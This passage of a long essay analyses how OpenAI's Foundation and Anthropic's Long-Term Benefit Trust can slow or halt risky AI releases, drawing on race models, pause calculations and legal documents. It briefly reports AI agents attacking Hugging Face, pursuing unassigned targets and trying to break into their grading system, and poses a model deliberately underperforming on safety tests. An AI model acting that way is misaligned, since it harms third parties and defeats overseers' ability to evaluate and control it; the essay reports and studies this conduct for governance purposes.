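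OpenAI is already fairly close to having legally required guardians. Fried and Reiter describe them as "regulator-required", because the company began as a non-profit supervised by Delaware and California and cannot easily discard its guardians. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also required the Foundation to add a director who did not sit on the for-profit company's board, a condition it met by appointing Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

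### Too weak or too insulated?

Critics draw opposite conclusions from this overlap between the boards. *OpenAI Report Card* presents it as a weakness, because the people who are supposed to put the mission first are also trying to raise the for-profit company's value. Fried and Reiter present it as a source of power, because those people have put themselves in charge of the business as well as the non-profit. The overlap alone cannot show which view is right, because that depends on how the directors vote when the mission and the share price conflict.

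Critics also disagree about what the 2023 crisis at OpenAI shows. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats it as evidence that guardians are too weak to resist staff and suppliers. Fried and Reiter see it as evidence that guardians are dangerous when investors cannot remove them. Both could be right. Investors had no legal means of stopping the board from dismissing Altman, but the board depended on employees and a supplier who could pressure it into reversing the decision.

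The choice of remedy depends on which problem is worse. If guardians usually give in to people who want profit, an investor override gives those people even more power. Stronger protection from dismissal will make damaging fights worse if guardians are more likely to start them than to give in. Toner's proposals for disclosure and independent audits could help in either case. Guardians who see reliable test results months before a launch can object while a delay would cause little disruption, and can show those results to the employees whose support they need.

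## The case that one company's board cannot slow its rivals

Even if Anthropic's trustees and directors read every test result and held back each model until it was safe, they would still govern only Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would keep training models, and customers who wanted a stronger model could buy it from them. Fried and Reiter make this point about unguarded rivals, and it applies however well a governing body is designed.

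Anthropic accepts much of the argument. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the company proposed in a report that leading laboratories slow down or pause together, and said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

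### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

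Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, capabilities differ so widely that dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

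Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of s = 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so this adds 0.008 to its expected value. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore benefits from lowering its safety, and so does its rival, by the same reasoning. This incentive disappears at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

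With no information, the safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A third team therefore raises the risk in this example to 67%, and five teams raise it to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, which is similar to OpenAI's promise in its 2018 Charter to assist a rival under certain conditions.

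Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If both teams in the example know who is ahead and by how much, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The gap between two randomly chosen capabilities averages one third, so the leader's safety level does too, and the risk rises from 50% to 67%. In 2013 they thought real developers knew almost nothing about capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their released models on public rankings.

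Armstrong and colleagues have every team follow the same strategy. They did not calculate what happens when a board constrains only one team, but their assumptions make it possible to do so. Suppose a perfect board fixes one team's safety at 1. If the other team doesn't notice and stays at 0.5, that team wins seven times in eight, and the risk falls only from 50% to about 44%. But if the other team knows that its rival will never cut corners, it can take more care too. Its best choice of safety rises to about 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12%. With two rivals that have no such board, the rivals mainly race each other, so the board lowers the risk only from 67% to about 50%, even if both rivals know about it.

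The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on setting µ and e at 1. The model also assumes a race that ends with one winner, whereas real developers release one model after another and the runner-up still has customers. Still, the calculation gives some reason to think that a board's restraint can help even when the company has competitors. Restraint helps more when there are few rivals and they can see that it is real.

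### How long a pause delays the frontier

If the leading company pauses while its rivals keep their pace, it delays the frontier by the length of the pause or by its lead over the nearest rival, whichever is shorter. If the pause lasts longer than the lead, the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped and advances the frontier from there. A company seven weeks ahead can therefore delay the frontier by two weeks with a two-week pause, but by only seven weeks with a year-long pause. A company that is not in the lead cannot delay the frontier by pausing.

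The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a rough idea of L. It combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led it after that, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, and Epoch tracks the leading model rather than the leading company. OpenAI's o1, for instance, took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one laboratory to another since GPT-4, or roughly once every three or four months. Epoch also records a new leader whenever a model beats the top score, even if the difference is within the margin of error. But a company that begins its pause halfway through a seven-week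 lead has only about three and a half weeks left.

The formula also leaves out any effect of a pause on how fast the rivals work. They might speed up if the leader's customers and investors moved to them, which would shorten the delay, or slow down if they had been learning from the leader's models, for example through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The pause also has to cover the leader's research. If the leader only postpones a release while its researchers carry on, it can resume from a more advanced position, and the next frontier model may arrive almost on time.

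### How much of the frontier the mission bodies cover

Epoch's mid-2026 scores show which developers were near the top of the index and which of them answered to a governance body charged with protecting a mission.

| Developer | Leading model by mid-June 2026 | Index score | Mission body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
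| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | None |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | None |

Only two of the companies had mission bodies, but those two held the top two places. Their newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still appeared to lead in November, judging by Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the other companies will find it hard to catch up.

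If this is right, the two bodies could achieve far more together than either could alone. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so one company was about a week behind the other. If both had paused, Google would have been the nearest rival. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, it was two weeks behind the first models to pass that model's score. By mid-June it had released nothing better, and its lag had grown to about 19 weeks. The delay that a pause by both leaders could achieve therefore depended heavily on when they began it.

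xAI made a weaker public commitment during its year as a Nevada benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that the company's stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment, and that Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report. xAI ended this status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on state records and a CNBC report. Its owner, Elon Musk, was in a lawsuit with OpenAI at the time, but the timing alone doesn't explain why he gave up the status. The company had no separate mission body that could object.

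Chinese developers limit how much even a pause by every American company could delay the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. The best open-weight models in Epoch's table are Chinese, so a year-long American pause might delay the frontier by about four months. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies lacked the computing power to keep up. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

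### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, who runs one of the two leading companies, also thinks one company's restraint is insufficient. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

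Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

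Amodei believes a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

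A year is about seven times the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, which means that no company with a typical lead could provide the time he wants by pausing alone. His plan accordingly depends on other companies and governments:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
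- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to check that each side complies.

Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he favours restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models against theft and unauthorised distillation. In the delay formula, these measures would lengthen L for the democratic countries as a group, letting them slow down for longer before anyone overtook them. The measures might also raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which would make the third step harder. Christiano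 likewise thinks coordination is necessary.

The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objects more fundamentally to leaving such decisions with companies. He wrote it just after OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model that did badly on safety tests. He approved of the decision but thought it negligent and naive to rely on any private company to make it. Some of OpenAI's users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and Google, Meta and xAI had large incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

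Part of this argument applies even to a company without rivals, because mission guardians do not answer to the public either. But a government with the power to decide may not want to use it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". As long as governments refuse to impose a slowdown, the practical choice is whether companies restrain themselves.

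### Whether rivals copy restraint

The delay formula assumes that rivals carry on as before, but sometimes they follow another company's lead. Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's commitment drew a matching pledge from its main competitor without any law or formal agreement.

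Even a modest chance that rivals will follow can lengthen the delay expected from a pause. Suppose a company with a seven-week lead pauses for 26 weeks. If its rivals ignore it, the delay is seven weeks, but if they all pause too, it is 26. A 20% chance that they all pause raises the expected delay to nearly 11 weeks.

But letting outside evaluators watch the work takes some staff time and gives up some secrecy, while a company that pauses for half a year could lose its place in the market. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant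 hopes that Musk might join a serious pause because he has often called superintelligence dangerous, but Musk's reply to Amodei gives that hope little support.

Amodei calls his broader theory of how good practices spread the "Race to the Top". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how it works in hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

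This account comes from an interested party, and companies could also become more alike for other reasons. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories facing similar pressure from regulators may have developed some of the same policies independently. Altman's pledge is better evidence than a general resemblance because it came soon after Anthropic's and referred to it directly. But Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

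Amodei admits that taking the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals' practices but also speeds up the field. If Anthropic gained a seven-week lead by moving the frontier forward seven weeks, and then used that lead to pause for seven weeks, the frontier would be back where it would have been without Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place.

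### What restraint can achieve if rivals carry on

A company that holds back can still help regulators. Jackson's proposed system would need people who know how to inspect a frontier developer, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If the arrangement works, other companies will find it harder to tell legislators that such access is impractical. Evaluators also give rivals more reason to believe that a company is being cautious, which matters because the perfect board in the two-team race did most of its good only when the other team knew about it. A governing body could help by insisting that evaluators publish their findings, including those that embarrass the company.

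A board can also reduce the harm its own company does, though how much this helps depends on the kind of harm. If a company refuses to sell a model that is good at breaking into networks, criminals may be able to use a rival's model a few weeks later. But the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents. Better containment at OpenAI could have prevented it regardless of what Google or Meta did.

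Suppose five developers each run a 2% risk per year of losing control of their agents in this way, independently of one another. The chance of at least one such incident in a given year is about 9.6%. A board that halves its own company's risk lowers the total to about 8.7%. The improvement is small because the other four companies carry on as before, but it doesn't depend on any of them slowing down. The reduction would matter more if the board governed the company with the most capable agents, since Amodei expects the damage from a swarm to grow with its abilities.

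## What OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can legally do

A governing body can make its own company safer only if it can overrule the managers and keep that power when someone objects. OpenAI's rules come mainly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement in which the state promised not to oppose the company's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general set very similar conditions. Anthropic's rules come from its certificate of incorporation and trust agreement. Anthropic described its structure to investors in the prospectus in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading.

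### How the Foundation controls OpenAI's business

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the for-profit company. While it keeps these shares, only the Foundation's board can appoint the for-profit company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on the company's certificate of incorporation. The other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

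This gives investors a limited way to punish cautious directors. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares when the structure took effect, so if it voted against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favour it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, the figure would fall to about 83%. Investors might wear a board down over several years, but they could not take control of it, because the Foundation would choose each removed director's replacement.

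Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive seems to be harder than it was in 2023, when a simple majority of the non-profit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, who found that since October 2025 a dismissal has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. Schizer testified for the plaintiff in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but his claim concerns the wording of the bylaws rather than anyone's motives.

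Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the for-profit company's board. If that board has no other members, dismissing him requires the votes of six of its eight non-employee directors, so three can block it. The Foundation could instead replace the directors who refused. If a simple majority of its board can do this, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need just four more votes, but those would have to come from people who serve on both boards with the directors being removed.

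### Which changes need consent and which need only notice

The for-profit company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or amend its governance guidelines. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares, to create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, or to weaken the rights of Class N in particular. A chief executive therefore could not escape the Foundation's control by persuading the for-profit board alone.

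The Foundation's board could give control away, since the memorandum lets it decide whether to part with the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the for-profit company, or an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant governance changes among Delaware's conditions.

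An attorney general who objects to a plan after receiving notice cannot veto it and would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court. But OpenAI cannot cancel the duty to give notice on its own, because the memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can halt

The SSC can order the for-profit company to reduce a risk, and the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting the release of a model or AI system. The committee can order a halt even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The company also had to agree to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The Foundation can therefore stop a release without replacing any directors.

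It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. The memorandum never mentions halting a training run. But the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and training is a large part of development, so its approval right may well cover a dangerous run. The company could argue that the committee may require measures "up to and including" a halted release, which suggests that it cannot require anything more drastic.

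Models that OpenAI uses internally before release raise the same difficulty. If the committee could not stop such use, that would be a serious gap, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The contract might settle both points, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026). The company had also not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, or explained which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, provides for stopping development when a model reaches a "critical" level, but this is a commitment by the company's management. As of September 2026, the framework did not mention the committee's power to order safeguards.

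When the committee or the for-profit directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission. A director could not properly vote to release a model because a delay would cost shareholders $2 billion. He could still argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals and so serve the mission, and it would be hard to prove that he was really thinking of the shareholders. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

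### What the committee can find out

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the SSC and is barred from being a director of the for-profit company. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, also has a vote only at the Foundation. Kolter can attend every meeting of the for-profit board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. These rights help little if managers fail to inform the for-profit board. Helen Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter shows that this is a realistic worry.

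The Foundation can also call on the for-profit company's staff, research and models free of charge, if it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the company disputes the need, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this is a strong power to investigate, much stronger than a right to attend meetings.

Using that power takes staff and time, however. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The members could request a new model's full test records but might not have time to read them before launch.

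### Directors with two loyalties

A person who sits on both OpenAI boards must serve the mission and the public as a Foundation director. As a director of the for-profit company, the same person must also weigh shareholders' interests on most questions outside safety and security. The memorandum requires these directors to attend yearly training on the difference, given by the for-profit company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

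Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, thinks the 2025 terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have reduced the non-profit mainly to giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that because so many directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

OpenAI says the Foundation holds a warrant in addition to its original 26% stake. The warrant entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The directors would not receive the gain themselves, but one who wants the Foundation to fund medical research could in good faith hope for a higher price. The mission-only rule should keep this consideration out of safety decisions, since the Foundation is a shareholder like any other, but it is hard to check whether the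 rule is followed.

Most of the for-profit company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe all of the Foundation's work. The description is still odd, because the Foundation can halt the company's releases.

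### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides its votes among five classes of common stock. Only one is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table follows the descriptions in NDTV Profit and Financial Express.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the votes on general matters |
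| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but generally has no other vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |

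Classes F, T and E carry no claim on the company's profits. (Anthropic's Class N has nothing in common with OpenAI's except the letter.)

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Classes A and F together elect the other three, so the founders can decide those elections without outside support. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those three seats. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven founders can direct 50.1% of the votes at Anthropic. When the founders agree, their voting power is somewhat higher because they also own ordinary Class A shares.

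### What the trust's directors can do

The trustees can choose and replace four of the company's seven directors, but they cannot cast those directors' votes. The four are a majority, so they could order the company to delay a model if they all agreed. If one dissented, the other three would need the vote of a director the founders helped elect.

Anthropic's directors also have different duties from OpenAI's. Even on a safety question, they must weigh shareholders' financial interests in the balancing that the PBC form requires. The trustees' purpose includes profit as well, since Morley and colleagues describe their duty as making sure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission.

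This difference probably matters little if a model might cause a catastrophe, because a director could easily justify a delay under either rule. It matters more when a long, costly delay would make a model only slightly safer, because OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders, while Anthropic's would have to consider it.

Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. A Reuters report does not mention the committee having any power to halt a release. The board or the bylaws would have to grant that power.

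The trust's control of the board has the side effect of helping management, because it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent nominating and corporate governance committee, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. She therefore helps oversee the board's governance while working for the chief executive, whom the board supervises.

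### How Anthropic chooses its trustees

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reassess one another, and any who want to stay need the approval of the other trustees rather than of investors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

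Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. One-year terms do not remove these doubts, because a group that began with people the founders trusted may keep choosing similar people even if nobody pressures it to.

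OpenAI has much the same weakness, since the Foundation's directors choose new directors. California's attorney general required the Foundation to add a director who sat only on the Foundation's board, but did not choose that person. Neither the public nor anyone acting for it chooses the overseers at either company.

### Who can overrule the trust after the listing

In 2023, investors could override Anthropic's trust only with a supermajority of stockholders, and the required supermajority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter praised this override as a "kill switch". The trustees and stockholders could also agree on changes together.

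The trustees can still be overruled after the listing, but apparently by different people. Zvi concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Zvi gives no voting threshold and doesn't say whether outside investors kept their own override. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

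If a supermajority rule counted votes as general shareholder matters do, outside investors could not use it on their own, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. With a two-thirds threshold, for example, Class F would give the founders 50.1%, and they would need only about a third of the Class A votes to reach it. If the rule counted Class A separately, investors might still have real influence.

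In the 2023 design, the trustees mainly had to fear being overridden by investors who had lost money through a delay. Now that founders and employees hold the override, the trustees have to fear the people who run the company, supported by their staff.

The structure's effect on safety depends on what the founders want. If Dario Amodei chose to hold back a profitable model and the other founders agreed, investors could not outvote them or replace a majority of the board. But if the trustees wanted a delay and the founders did not, the founders might be able to strip the trustees of their power if the staff went along. Employees who joined for the mission might refuse. Others would be thinking of their shares, or would trust the founders more than they trusted the five part-time outsiders.

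The requirement that the founders consent to an override also weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic's design. With that requirement, the override protects investors much less, and it does not make the trustees any more independent of management.

### When the founders leave

According to The Straits Times, founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, and they can also be removed for cause. The remaining members continue to direct all 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so if only three were left, two of them could decide how to use that majority. The special share starts to lose its power once no more than two founders or their successors remain, after which a transition period begins. Reaching that point could take a long time because successors count.

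After Class F disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve staggered three-year terms. Companies have often used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because even a buyer who owned most of the shares would need more than one election to replace most of the board. This would matter most if the trust had also lost its special share, since the trust would elect the majority of the board as long as it held that share.

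Zvi expects the trust to become much stronger than it is today and run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because it would still choose most of the directors and no group of founders would have half of the other votes. But he thinks the trust looks well suited to general corporate governance rather than to AI safety.

Anthropic's rules also cover the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone not bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions only permit caution and don't require it, which is why Anthropic created the trust.

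### The two sets of powers compared

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The Foundation's board appoints all of them | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes can decide the other three |
| Removing directors | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within a yearly limit | The trust for its four, and shareholders, led by the founders, for the other three |
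| Stopping a release | The chief executive, the for-profit board or the SSC | The chief executive or the board, with the trust acting only through its directors |
| Stopping training | The chief executive or the for-profit board, and possibly the SSC | The same people as for a release |
| Changing the rules | The for-profit company with the Foundation's approval, after notice to the attorneys general for the largest changes | Several parties together, though founders and employees can overrule the trust |

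### One doubtful model at both companies

Imagine a new model has passed all its developer's tests for dangerous abilities and is due for release on Friday. On Monday, an outside researcher warns the overseers that the model may have recognised the tests and performed badly on purpose. The overseers want three more weeks of testing, but the chief executive thinks the evidence is too weak.

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group would already have assessed the model and recommended safeguards, and Altman or someone he designated would have approved the release. Kolter should have the safety information that went to the for-profit board. He could ask for the test records and for staff to explain them, and the committee could meet on Tuesday or Wednesday. If the committee was still worried, it could halt the release or require the extra tests first. The memorandum does not require it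 to wait for a shareholder vote, the for-profit board's consent or an attorney general.

The company could still resist by arguing that the researcher's doubt was too vague to count as a safety issue, or by taking so long to produce the records that the committee had to decide without them. But if the committee was willing to act on incomplete evidence, it could stop Friday's release and argue about the details afterwards. An executive who released the model anyway would be violating a contract as well as defying the committee, and the Foundation could replace the for-profit directors who let it happen.

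At Anthropic, it is less clear who would decide first. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model, so management might approve the release without a board vote. Narasimhan and Liddell could question the decision in the safety and risk committee and ask the full board to intervene. If the trust's four directors agreed with them, the board could order a delay before Friday.

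The trustees would have to work through those directors. Under the 2023 terms they could request the test results, although the company could withhold some information. They also had a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but that might not help if management had approved the release without the board. A trustee who heard about the warning on Monday could telephone the directors that evening, and the directors might change their minds if they knew the trustees were willing to replace them.

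If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them without a shareholder campaign, because the trust holds the only Class T share. But the trustees would have to agree among themselves, find qualified replacements and wait for the new directors to study the evidence. They would probably not finish by Friday. Removing the directors would also cause a public crisis at a listed company, over a suspicion that three weeks of testing might disprove. The founders could also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

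The contrast would be smaller if the researcher's warning came while the model was still in training. Anthropic's board could stop a training run just as it could stop a release, and the trustees would have the same indirect influence over either decision. OpenAI's committee would have to rely on its less certain authority over "development". If the company denied that this authority covers training, the Foundation would have to persuade or replace the for-profit directors, much as Anthropic's trustees would. Most of the people voting on whether to replace those directors would be the directors themselves.

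## Whether anyone can enforce a charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

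OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the promise as part of the company's structure, listing it beside the cap on investors' returns as a way of giving the company good incentives.

### A promise to nobody in particular

Suppose Anthropic told OpenAI that it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and asked OpenAI to stop competing. The Charter would allow OpenAI to reply that the estimate was too high, that Anthropic's values were wrong, or that the two companies had not yet agreed on the details. Anthropic would also struggle to bring a case, because it signed no contract with OpenAI and gave nothing in return for the promise. The Charter says OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but that gives no particular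 person a right to sue.

OpenAI could even argue that the condition can no longer arise, because no other project can reach AGI first if OpenAI already has it. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which would be hard to test in court.

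OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, like its Charter, used the term AGI. Under the contract, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once it was judged to have reached AGI. In April 2026, the two companies changed the contract so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of what the technology can do. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for that change, but it could abandon the Charter's promise without outside approval.

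OpenAI may already have dropped the Charter's promise to stop and assist. The day before the new Microsoft terms, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI's work without mentioning that promise, though he did promise to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. He wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

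### What shareholders can sue over

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

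Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which valued the outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). On that basis:

- **The 2% threshold** is about $26 billion of stock. Even a co-founder with 245 million shares falls slightly short of it.
- **The $2 million threshold** is about 20,600 shares, or roughly one 650,000th of the company.

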